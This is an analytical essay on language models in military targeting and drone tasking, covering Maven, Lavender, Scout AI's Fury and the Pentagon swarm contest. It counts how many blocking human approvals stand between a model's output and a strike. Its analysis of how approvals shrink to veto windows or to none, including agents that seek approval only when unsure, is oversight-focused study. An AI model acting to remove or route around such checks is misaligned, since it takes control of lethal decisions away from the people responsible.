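Published accounts disagree about whether the language model nominates targets. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, says that Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps synchronize Maven's other modules and AI models and serves as a sophisticated interface for the operator. It argues that Claude is an add-on, because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate large language models. Palantir's platform also offered other AI models before Claude reached the classified networks.

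The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* describes a larger role for Claude. Two people familiar with the system told the newspaper that during planning for the Iran campaign, Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance.

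In March 2026, a defense official described something between the two to MIT Technology Review, in which chatbots could rank targets and people would check the results. The official was describing a possible use, so the account does not establish what Claude did in Iran.

Neither side's evidence is strong. Defense One's argument about the age of the components shows that Maven can work without Claude, but a component that engineers added late can still write nominations. The Post's sources were close to the system, but they described what Maven and Claude did together, so the coordinates, for instance, may have come from an intelligence database rather than from Claude. Later articles in The Decoder and Responsible Statecraft repeat the Post's account, so they add little independent confirmation. Manson attributes a fivefold rise in the number of targets processed each day to language models,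 but a better interface could explain that rise as well as a model that proposes targets could.

The accounts may also be compatible. Vision models and databases could supply the objects and their locations, and Claude could search that information, then assemble and rank a list when an officer asks. Different people might describe Claude's role as providing an interface or as generating targets.

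### A count for each account

If Claude is used as an interface, its output is often a database query or a command to another module. Suppose an officer asks for all launchers more than 300 meters from a school, and Claude writes a query that omits the distance condition. The search returns 40 launchers, including three beside schools. All 40 are real, so the target records contain nothing false, and the later approvers don't know that anyone asked for a distance limit.

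Only the officer who typed the request can notice the mistake. A is one if the screen shows the query or the distances. If it shows only the list, A is zero unless the collateral damage estimate reveals the schools. So the role that sounds furthest from a weapon can have the lowest count. Showing the officer the query in plain words would be an easy way to restore the check.

The mistake is easier to see if Claude nominates targets. Suppose it proposes striking a warehouse that it identifies as a missile store. In a deliberate strike, a targeteer has to accept the proposal before the target goes through the five approvals in the doctrinal baseline, so A is six. In a dynamic strike through the operations center, the baseline is two or three, so adding the targeteer makes A three or four. The targeteer's acceptance may not add protection, because the targeteer used to write the nomination.

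A wrong coordinate is a different mistake, and fewer people may count as decision points for it. An approver who sees only the target's name and a ten-digit grid reference can't tell that one digit is wrong, but could if a satellite image of that spot showed a bakery instead of a warehouse.

The Arms Control Association also describes a loop in which the system can review damage reports after an attack and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. Each entry on a new list is a new model output, so approvals of the first list don't carry over to it.

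If the model only ranks targets that people have already chosen, part of the human review comes before the model's output and doesn't count. Suppose the staff have vetted and validated 300 targets and have enough aircraft for 100. The model ranks an apartment building with a suspected command post above an isolated fuel depot because it overrates the command post, and the building takes the depot's place among the 100. The ranking has changed which target the aircraft bomb, even though it added none to the list.

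The person who checks the ranking and the joint force commander, who approves the list in order of priority, can both catch this mistake. The air component commander sees a day's missions and the crew sees a target, but neither is shown the depot for comparison. A is therefore two for a deliberate strike. In a dynamic strike, the same officer may check the ranking and approve the attack, so A is one or two.

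If MSS users are allowed to use Claude in all three ways, the lowest count applies, so an outside observer counting approvals doesn't have to decide which account of Claude is right.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel used AI to nominate targets in Gaza before language models had a documented role in American targeting. Its two best-known systems are Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which marks buildings. Neither is a language model. Both belong to a wider family of software that *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes as gathering and sorting intelligence to support targeting decisions.

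Intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that before authorizing a strike on a person Lavender had marked, a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on the case, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

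The two accounts may well give the same count. In the officers' version, one reviewer sees the name, can reject it and has to say yes, so A is one for the claim that this person is a militant. The pilot's approval doesn't count for this claim because a pilot cannot judge from the air whether a man in a house belongs to an armed group. In the army's version, an analyst also has to approve the target, so A is at least one. The accounts differ on what the approval consists of, which A does not measure.

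Responsible Statecraft puts Lavender's false-positive rate at 10 percent. If that means the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, it amounts to 100 in every 1,000. A reviewer who checked only each person's sex would approve every man among those 100 and would need about five and a half hours to review all 1,000. The Brennan Center, citing media investigations, says Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly.

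Gospel's nominations may pass one more useful check, because a crew with a camera might see patients outside a building that the software marked as a headquarters. A can therefore be two for that mistake. The same will hold for language models, since people along the path can check a claim about a building more easily than a claim about someone's identity.

### The first Maven strikes in Somalia

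A count of approvals can't show whether a tool has led to more or fewer civilian deaths. The main attempt to find out for Maven is Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept. It examines alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's vision algorithms arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side. The last row is calculated from them.

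| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes explains roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but that increase may be due to chance. About 9 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and somewhat more than 30 in the second. Even if the risk had not changed, a gap of that size between the shares of strikes that harmed civilians would appear about a quarter of the time.

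A before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes, even though one would expect more strikes from a tool meant to find more targets. According to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The looser rules applied for about 9 of the 24 months before Maven arrived and presumably for all of the 24 months after, so they alone could have produced a rise in strikes.

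The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. This change could have reduced A even without AI, if it gave one person two roles on the path.

It is also unclear how much the analysts used Maven. Manson told Hendrix that the first algorithms in Somalia flickered on and off, picked up everything and distracted the operators, who soon stopped using them. The project then sent someone to work alongside the analysts and persuade them to try again. The algorithms may therefore have had almost no influence on strikes for part of the "after" period. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest.

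*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026, the version published by The Intercept) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The numbers support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm, and they can't rule out that it prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. A comparison with a similar conflict where Maven was introduced later would be more informative, and a record of which strikes began with an AI detection would be better still.

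Shabibi also describes a single attack in enough detail to count the human decision points. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in helicopters. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends were farm laborers on their way home. He lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim.

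A is two when counted from the detection, because the ground commander and the helicopter crew both came after it. But the detection was correct, since there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was judging the people in it to be a threat. The commander apparently made that judgment, so only the crew could still catch it, and A counted from the mistake is one. A language model that wrote "hostile vehicle approaching" would make both the detection and the judgment. The count would then start from its sentence, and the commander would become a check on it.

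### The counts for nominations

For deliberate strikes, T barely changes, because a nomination that a model writes in seconds still has to wait for the air tasking order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could shorten the cycle's 72 hours of planning, but the software they propose does not exist yet. They consider access to data a bigger obstacle than programming, because individual units keep much of what planners need in their own slides and spreadsheets. For the same reason, H stays at about three on this path, which runs from MSS into the tasking order, then into the squadron's planning software, and then into the aircraft.

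All values of A and H below are estimates based on the doctrinal baseline and the public descriptions of MSS.

| Output and path | A | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination, deliberate strike | 6, or 5 if the air component commander approves both list and plan | about 3 | 72–120 hours |
| Nomination, dynamic strike | 3 or 4, or 2 if one user nominates and approves | about 1 | minutes |
| Ranking of existing targets, deliberate strike | 2 | about 3 | 72–120 hours, or about 36 for a late entry |
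| Ranking of existing targets, dynamic strike | 1 or 2 | about 1 | minutes |
| Faulty query that leaves no trace in the target record | 1, or 0 if the user sees only the results | about 3, or 1 if dynamic | minutes to days |

On the MSS board, a nomination belongs in the first row of this table if its card is in the "deliberate" column and in the second row if its card is in the "dynamic" column. A unit that lets a language model choose the column should report the dynamic count for all its nominations.

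## Counting for asset tasking

Asset tasking assigns an aircraft, launcher or drone to attack a target that people have already accepted. A language model can recommend this pairing and leave a person to give the order, or it can write the order itself as a command that a machine carries out. A recommended pairing still has to go through several people before a strike, but a command to a drone may go through one person or none.

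### Recommending a pairing

In MSS, an algorithm ranks the available weapons, as it did with the Stryker's machine gun in Stanley's demonstration. A language model could take over that ranking or turn it into a written recommendation. If the model recommends a crewed helicopter for an urgent target, the user who picks the weapon, the officer who approves the attack and the helicopter's crew can each refuse, so A is three. If one user both picks the weapon and approves the attack, A is two.

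A is also three in a deliberate strike, counting the planner who accepts the pairing of aircraft and target, the air component commander and the aircrew. The joint force commander's approval of the target list does not count because it comes before planners match aircraft with targets. T is roughly 36 to 60 hours, shorter than for a nomination, because planners start this work about 36 hours before a 24-hour order takes effect.

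Some bad pairings are easy to see, such as an aircraft without enough fuel to get back, but others are hard to notice because an earlier check seems to cover them. Suppose a target stands near a clinic, and analysts have estimated low civilian harm from a 250-pound bomb. The aircraft with those bombs is short of fuel, so the model recommends one that carries 2,000-pound bombs. If the analysts run the estimate again, everybody learns that the expected harm is higher. If the software copies the old rating into the new pairing, the planner and the commander see "expected civilian harm: low". The crew knows what it is carrying but not which bomb the analysts assumed. A is then zero for this mistake. Displaying the assumed weapon beside the rating would bring A back to two, or to three if the crew also sees the rating.

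### How the approvals disappear

Three fairly small changes can take the urgent path from three approvals to none. The first replaces the helicopter with a drone that takes its orders from software, so there is no crew to refuse. The second has the model assign the drone instead of recommending it, so the user no longer chooses. The officer's approval remains, and it counts as long as it comes after the model has written the command. In the third change, the officer instead tells the model in advance to attack any launcher in the valley. A is then zero, although the same officer has permitted the attack.

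Ten drones that each need a new command every five seconds would need 120 commands a minute, too many for anyone to approve individually. Designers therefore have to decide what a person approves, and the obvious candidates are the plan at the start and the weapon release at the end. A person reading the plan can notice that it specifies the wrong valley or the wrong type of target. Checking the drone's camera image just before the attack can reveal that a supposed launcher is a cement mixer, whichever earlier command led the drone there.

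### Scout AI's demonstration

Scout AI (2026), a Californian start-up, published a film in February 2026 in which its software, the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, directed a ground vehicle and several drones. A commander gave Fury an objective in plain English, and the machines found a truck and blew it up. The company says they were real machines and that nobody scripted or manually operated them. TechSpot, a technology news site that draws partly on an interview in Wired, adds the sizes of the models and a rough timing. Together the two accounts give this chain:

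1. A person enters an order.
2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, writes a plan.
3. According to the company, the commander approves the plan.
4. The large model hands out tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters, which run on the ground vehicle and the drones.
5. Each small model sends commands to the software that drives or flies its vehicle.
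6. The ground vehicle reaches its waypoint and releases the drones, and one of the aircraft identifies the truck.
7. Software clears a drone to detonate its charge on impact.

The person's order comes before any model output, so it adds nothing to A. The clearance in the last step adds nothing either, because no person gives it.

Between the plan and the explosion, there is one handoff from the large model to the drone's model and another from the drone's model to flight control. A third is likely if a separate program controls the charge. H is therefore about three, though there may be a fourth handoff. Scout AI says that Fury gives each vehicle its tasks in natural language, and also that it writes instructions in JSON, a common data format, to fit each vehicle's interface. These could be two steps or two descriptions of the same step.

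Fury works with drones from different manufacturers and, by design, hands off flight control to the low-level code that already keeps each one stable, according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*. That code can keep a drone from crashing, but nothing in the description suggests that it could recognize a wrong target.

T is a few minutes from the plan. From the last commands to the drone it is seconds.

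### One approval or none

A is one if nothing moved until the commander approved the plan. TechSpot does not mention this approval and reports that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. The two accounts are compatible, since the commander could have approved the plan before the vehicles set off and not intervened afterward. Flaherty, in *Swarm control*, also describes the approval, but in nearly the same words as the company's press release, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

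Even by the company's account, the approval covers only the plan. One of the aircraft identified the truck after the mission had begun. Fury then redirected the other vehicles, changed their tasks and worked out the next actions. These were new model outputs. The commander had approved an attack on a truck that fitted some description, but nobody seems to have approved this particular truck. If the drone had picked a similar truck parked nearby, A would have been zero for that mistake.

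The company also says that a human operator stayed in the loop "for supervision". If the operator had a working stop control, this was a veto window, which doesn't add to A. It may have worked well in the test, where an engineer was watching a single truck on a closed range. An operator supervising several strikes at once would have much less chance to step in.

Commands written after the approval can introduce serious errors into more missions than the plan does, even if each command is far more reliable than the plan. Suppose 5 percent of plans contain a serious error and the commander catches nine in ten of these, so 0.5 percent of missions start with a bad plan. The models then write 30 more commands, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error. About 3 percent of missions will have at least one bad command, six times as many as start with a bad plan. The real rates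 are unknown. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by TechSpot, points out that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

A time-stamped log of the test would be enough to count most of the decision points. It would show whether any vehicle moved before the commander approved the plan, and whether anyone confirmed the truck between its identification and the explosion. A recording of the commander's screen would show whether the plan specified a place, a description or only an objective. Such records may well exist, because Flaherty reports that Scout uses a tool that stores engineers' spoken notes from field tests, synchronized with the video and telemetry.

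The log couldn't show what would have happened if the commander had said nothing. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test, withhold the approval and see whether the vehicles stay put. A second run, with the supervisor pressing stop at different moments, would show how long the veto window lasts.

These tests would give the count for a demonstration, but the count for a military unit depends on its rules. Scout AI estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy. A unit that later used Fury could require a person to confirm each target, which would raise A, or switch off plan approval for urgent missions, which would lower A to zero.

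### The Pentagon's prize for plain-language control

Others besides Scout AI are working on this. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which also runs Thunderforge, opened a $100 million contest for software that gets machines to carry out a commander's intent. DIU (2026) says commanders should be able to give orders by voice, text or touch, and the software should work with vehicles of any make. The US Navy is a partner in the contest, as is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones.

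One reason for the Pentagon's drone swarm contest is a shortage of people. Ukrainian units assign a soldier to every drone, but commanders can't spare that many, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Usually, each drone has its own operator, who can refuse to attack. If one person commands ten drones through a language model, nine of those operators are gone, and the remaining one gives orders before the model acts.

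Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for bidders. One of them, "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", is harmless. Another tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry out that order, the software has to judge what counts as a threat and how to respond when one crosses. If it may respond by attacking, the order is a standing approval, and A is zero for the judgment that triggers the attack.

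Under the guidance, the software must also work over an intermittent radio link and may eventually have to run with no outside connection. This matters more for A than anything else in the requirements. Suppose a unit's rules require a person to confirm every target. If a drone that loses its link must wait or fly home, the confirmation is still blocking and A is one. A is zero if the drone may continue the attack, because the rules then permit a path with no approval, even if the link fails on only one mission in fifty. The sample orders and requirements that Breaking Defense quotes don't specify which behavior a bidder should build.

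Bidders must show operators how good the link really is, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is sensible because an operator who believes the stop button works may put off pressing it. The requirement gives operators a more accurate idea of whether they can veto an action, but a veto window still doesn't count as an approval.

The published requirements include few other human steps. The software must stay within the operator's limits, according to NextGen Defense, but the operator sets these in advance. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants the human, "the ethical decision maker", to always understand what the system is doing and why. But understanding an attack does not give someone a way to prevent it. A winning entry might still include a blocking approval, as Scout AI says Fury does, but the published requirements do not mandate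 one.

### Who takes part, and what translation covers

DIU chose a handful of entrants and has not named most of them. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are among those chosen and expect to work on the whole project. Two other successful bids, one led by the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, include OpenAI's technology. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), that technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority.

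Google was also selected but withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic's bid, which was not selected, would have used Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the drones. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* cites a person familiar with the bid, who said that a human could still monitor the system and stop it if necessary. As described, that is a veto window, so the bid is consistent with an A of zero despite the company's stated limits on autonomous weapons.

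Some defense officials told Manson that generative AI should be limited to translation and should not control how drones behave. This would remove many opportunities for error, because the model would write one output per order instead of a continuous stream, but it would not add a check on that output. If an officer says "strike the vehicles north of the bridge" and the model writes coordinates for an area south of it, the drone-control software carries out that output as written. A is zero even though the model has only translated the order.

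A read-back would fix this with little effort. The software would show the area on a map, state its interpretation of the order, and wait for the officer to confirm. A would then be one for a translation mistake. The same step would catch errors in speech recognition, which is probably the contest's hardest problem, according to Breaking Defense. A read-back would not prevent the drones from later mistaking a bus for a military truck inside the correct area.

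The contest has five phases, according to Manson. It starts with software alone and moves on to live vehicles, then to "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally to "launch to termination". Entrants have to complete each phase to reach the next. The plan was to finish in about six months, which would have been the summer of 2026. The reports from February to April name companies that entered or left but give no test results, so they show what the Pentagon wants but not whether the software can do it.

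A separate DIU prize, also worth $100 million, is for uncrewed boats that carry and launch attack drones, and its first entries were due on August 10, 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels*. Each boat must carry at least two drones that can strike a target and report the damage. Software from the first contest could presumably command such boats.

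### Lattice and the agents that might replace it

Anduril's Lattice already does much of this work. It merges sensor data into one picture, recommends actions such as sending a drone for a closer look, and turns an operator's decisions into tasks for the vehicles and weapons connected to it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) found no public evidence as of April 2026 that a language-model agent runs at Lattice's core. Anduril was one of three companies the Pentagon picked in 2024 to write software for coordinating swarms of thousands of drones, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Anduril, L3 for Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2024).

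Lattice on its own has no count of the kind used here, because the count starts from a language model's output and Lattice alone doesn't supply one. It can be counted once someone connects a language model to it, as Thunderforge does for planning. If the model's text goes to a planner who then tasks a drone through Lattice, the planner adds one to A. If the text instead goes into Lattice as a task, Lattice adds a handoff but no approval.

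Davidovic expects language-model agents to take over the functions of systems like Lattice, and argues that human judgment becomes ineffectual wherever they do. One reason is that such an agent can assign sensors and other equipment by itself and determine when to request human input. If the agent requests approval only when its confidence is low, the approval is not blocking, because the agent proceeds without it when its confidence is high. A is then zero, and nobody reviews the mistakes the agent makes with high confidence.

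Davidovic also imagines an agent given the directive "maintain air superiority over sector 7". It would set its own sub-goals, such as watching for threats and coordinating intercepts, and reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar. The directive doesn't specify a target, time or weapon, so the agent has to choose all three.

The conclusion seems too strong for tasking, however. Engineers can put the approval outside the agent, such as in a separate program that blocks each weapon command until a person approves it. The agent's initiative doesn't remove that check. Davidovic's argument is stronger when applied to the information the approver sees, because the agent will have chosen which sensors to use and which of their reports to rely on. The approval still adds one to A, but the approver may have no independent evidence for disagreeing.

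### Munitions that choose their own aim point

A munition with its own sensors can take over part of the choice that a person would otherwise make. That part is minor if an operator selects a tank and the missile steers toward its engine, because the operator has still chosen what to destroy. When the munition chooses the object, the last human decision comes earlier.

In the earlier loitering munition example, the drone circled for 20 minutes after an officer approved its launch, and an operator confirmed the target 30 seconds before impact. Now suppose the drone's recognition software picks the target and no operator confirms it.

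| | Operator confirms the target | Munition picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| T | 30 min 30 s | 30 min 30 s |
| Last required human decision | 30 s before impact | 20 min 30 s before impact |
| What that decision is about | One vehicle on a screen | An area and a type of target |

T doesn't change, so a count should come with the time of the last human decision. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometers an hour covers more than 13 kilometers in 20 minutes. The launcher the officer had in mind may have left the area, and a school bus may have entered it.

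The officer's approval still counts as a decision point if the model wrote the wrong area or type of target, because the officer could read both. It doesn't count for a mistake about which vehicle to attack, because the munition had not yet found one when the officer approved the task. Suppose the area holds 4 launchers and 200 other vehicles, and the recognition software identifies every launcher but also mistakes 1 in 100 of the other vehicles for launchers. It will then identify about six vehicles as launchers, two of them wrongly. If the munition attacks one of the six at random, it has a one in three chance of hitting a vehicle that nobody meant to attack.

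An operator who can still abort the dive has a veto window only while the radio link works and someone is watching. If an onboard language model picks the target, as the small models on Scout AI's drones might, that choice is a model output with its own count: no approvals, one or two handoffs and a few seconds.

A Pentagon test called Swarm Forge, held on January 8, 2026, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to identify the last human decision. One "brain" drone led three expendable drones, which hit three simulated tanks within seconds, according to Breaking Defense. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone identifies what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, said a single operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The accounts may differ because the narrator was describing what the system is meant to do eventually and Auterion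 was describing this test.

According to Auterion, a person chose each tank shortly before the strike, but according to the narrator, the last human decision may have been to launch the drones. Neither mentions a language model. If a language model had assigned the drones after the operator designated the tanks, A would have been zero for any drone the model sent to the wrong vehicle.

### The counts for tasking

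The values of A and H below are estimates. The rows for drone commands assume the vehicles have no crew and no person has to confirm the target before the attack.

| Output and path | A | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended pairing, deliberate strike | 3 | about 3 | about 36–60 hours |
| Recommended pairing, dynamic strike by a crewed aircraft | 3, or 2 if one user picks the weapon and approves the attack | about 1 | minutes |
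| Plan approved once, mistake visible in the plan | 1 | about 3 | minutes |
| Plan approved once, mistake in a later command | 0 | 1 to 3 | seconds to minutes |
| Direct command | 0, or 1 for a mistake that a read-back would show | about 3 | seconds to minutes |

A unit that approves a plan once and then lets the models write commands should report zero human decision points and list the plan approval beside that count. It could report one only if a person had to confirm the object before each attack and the drone had to hold its fire when it couldn't reach that person.

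## Measuring the time behind each approval

A blocking approval adds one to A whether the approver studies a target for an hour or three seconds. T doesn't measure that study time either. In a deliberate strike, a target's file may spend the 72 to 96 hours of the planning cycle moving between offices, and the approving officer may look at it for one minute.

T sets only an upper limit on review time. If three people examine a target one after another on a five-minute path, they spend at most five minutes on it in total. A three-day path allows a long examination but doesn't show that one took place.

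The Army developed MSS in the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images of an Army base, and the system passed the target to a Marine missile unit, which struck it. The "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, and by 2024 it took less than one. These times don't show how long an officer spent reviewing the target. If the review took 30 seconds on both occasions, it didn't get shorter. If it took ten minutes in 2020, it has since been cut by at least nine, unless the check now happens before or after the pass.

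### The formula

When nobody has timed the reviewers, their workload gives an estimate:

review time per item = reviewers × working time ÷ items

If 20 people make 1,000 decisions in an hour, they have an average of 72 seconds of staff time per decision (20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000). If one person has to approve all 1,000 in that hour, that person has an average of 3.6 seconds per approval.

The 72 seconds must cover everything the staff do with a target, including confirming its location, choosing a weapon and talking to the unit that will fire. If each target needed three approvals, each approval would get 24 seconds even if all 20 staff did nothing else.

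Dividing the length of a shift by the number of targets gives an average, which usually overstates the time available for each one. Approvers also answer the phone and attend briefings, and targets tend to arrive in bunches. An approver who handles 240 targets in a 12-hour shift has an average of three minutes for each, but if 100 of them arrive in the same hour, each of those gets 36 seconds. It is better to do the calculation for the busiest hour.

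The formula can also be reversed to find how many reviewers a unit needs. To examine 1,000 targets an hour for five minutes each, a unit would need 84 reviewers. A second five-minute examination of each target would double that number.

### Where the 20 people and the 1,000 decisions come from

The 20 people and the 1,000 decisions an hour come from separate claims. The 20 people were the exercise cell that matched the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope MSS will make 1,000 decisions an hour possible. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, repeated both claims in a May 2025 speech (Whitworth (2025), *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*) and still described the second as a vision. So 72 seconds and 3.6 seconds are what the goal would mean for a 20-person cell, and no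 one has reported a cell working at that pace.

It is also unclear who would make the decisions. Probasco writes of firing units in general, while Army Times describes the goal as helping "a commander" with 1,000 decisions an hour. If ten units split the decisions evenly and each had its own approver, each approver would have 36 seconds per decision instead of 3.6.

The 1,000 decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, which could make the goal less alarming. If 900 are obvious dismissals that take 20 seconds each, they use 5 of the 20 staff hours and leave nine minutes of staff time for each of the other 100 targets. A single approver who spent two seconds on each dismissal would have 18 seconds for each of the others.

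The comparison with 2003 calls for some caution because the newer cell was taking part in an exercise. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Nobody has to check whether civilians live near the targets, so a cell doing the same work in a war might need more people or time.

### Targets per day and targets per hour

Manson's figures cover MSS as a whole. According to GZERO Media, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. An approval post staffed around the clock has 86,400 seconds a day, or about 86 seconds per target at the lower rate and 17 at the higher one. The 17-second figure is slightly below the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described for Lavender.

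Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says MSS can already nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. That figure may be the Army's goal reported as something already achieved, though software could well produce nominations at that rate if nobody had to read them.

Of Manson's figures, 5,000 targets a day is much more plausible than 5,000 an hour. At the hourly rate, one approver would have 0.7 seconds per target. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war as ten times what was possible before MSS, which implies an earlier rate of about 100 a day. Multiplying 100 by the tenfold gain from computer vision and the fivefold gain from language models, both from Manson's book, gives 5,000 a day. This match also suggests that the 5,000 may have been calculated from the two rough multipliers rather than counted from actual targets.

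The meaning of "process" is uncertain too. A processed target might be one that an officer approved, or one whose records the software pulled together for someone to read later. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models speed up the steps that allow a quick decision, rather than finding the targets in images. The 17-second figure applies only if one person has to approve all 5,000 targets.

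### Why the strike rate in Iran is not an approval rate

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first-day figure of more than 1,000 targets at a briefing described in Lopez (2026), *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Dividing a day by 1,000 again gives 86 seconds per target, but that average means very little here because Caine said the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets, and that long-range weapons hit hundreds of preplanned ones. A commander who spent an hour a day for 60 days reviewing 1,000 targets would have spent 3.6 minutes on each, even if all the weapons landed within 24 hours.

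Some targets may have needed same-day approval. Manson told Bateman that many targets would have been moving and that some may have been dynamic. If 200 of the first 1,000 were dynamic, a single approval post would have had about seven minutes for each.

The head start matters less over a longer period, because staff presumably have to keep adding targets. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* reports that Caine later said US forces had struck more than 11,000 targets in 30 days, which averages about 370 a day.

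In 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine. It sent the Ukrainians 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. The Ukrainians then decided what to strike, so these are daily counts of targets shared rather than attacks approved.

The table applies the formula to all these rates. It assumes that every post has someone on duty for the whole period and that each item needs attention on the day it is counted.

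| Rate | What it describes | One approver | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Army goal | 3.6 s | 72 s |
| 5,000 a day | Targets processed with language models | 17 s | about 6 min |
| 1,000 a day | Targets processed without them | 86 s | about 29 min |
| about 370 a day | Average strikes on Iran over 30 days | about 4 min | about 79 min |
| 267 a day | Targets passed to Ukraine on the record day | about 5 min | about 108 min |

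The strikes on Iran averaged about 7 percent of the 5,000 targets a day that MSS can supposedly process. Either staff handled many targets that they didn't strike, or 5,000 is the system's maximum. Either way, the people who approved strikes may have had minutes for each one. They may have had much less for a moving launcher, because they couldn't review that strike during the quiet hours before the launcher appeared.

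### When targets arrive faster than people can examine them

Suppose an officer needs three minutes to examine a nomination properly and can therefore handle 20 an hour. If 30 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 10 an hour. After six hours, 60 nominations are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait three hours.

The officer can keep up by skimming each nomination in two minutes. Nominations can wait without harm if the target is a bridge, but a mobile launcher will be gone. If the officer drops some nominations, nobody attacks those targets, which is how a blocking approval is supposed to work. But the unit also misses real launchers, and its commander may be tempted to let unanswered nominations proceed. That would turn the approval into a veto window and reduce A by one.

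Nominations start to queue well before the officer is overloaded, because they don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait is 3 minutes at 10 nominations an hour, 9 minutes at 15, and 27 minutes at 18. At 18 an hour, the approval seems to take half an hour, though the officer spends only three minutes on each target. A commander who wants to save that half hour might remove the approval. Adding a second officer with the same authority would cut the average wait to less than a minute and leave A unchanged.

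A language model that writes nominations increases the number reviewers receive without making the reviewers read any faster. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 nomination in 20 is wrong and a reviewer with enough time catches 90 percent of the wrong ones. At 1,000 nominations a day, 5 wrong ones get through. At 5,000 a day, 25 get through if the reviewer is equally careful. If the reviewer has to skim and catches only half, 125 get through, which is 25 times as many as at 1,000 a day.

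### The case that software leaves more time for judgment

People who built and studied MSS expect the opposite. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, estimated that gathering data used to take 97 percent of the time, which left 3 percent for analysis. By that estimate, an analyst who had an hour for a target spent less than two minutes thinking about it. If software delivers the data in two minutes, the analyst can study it for ten and still finish in a fifth of the time.

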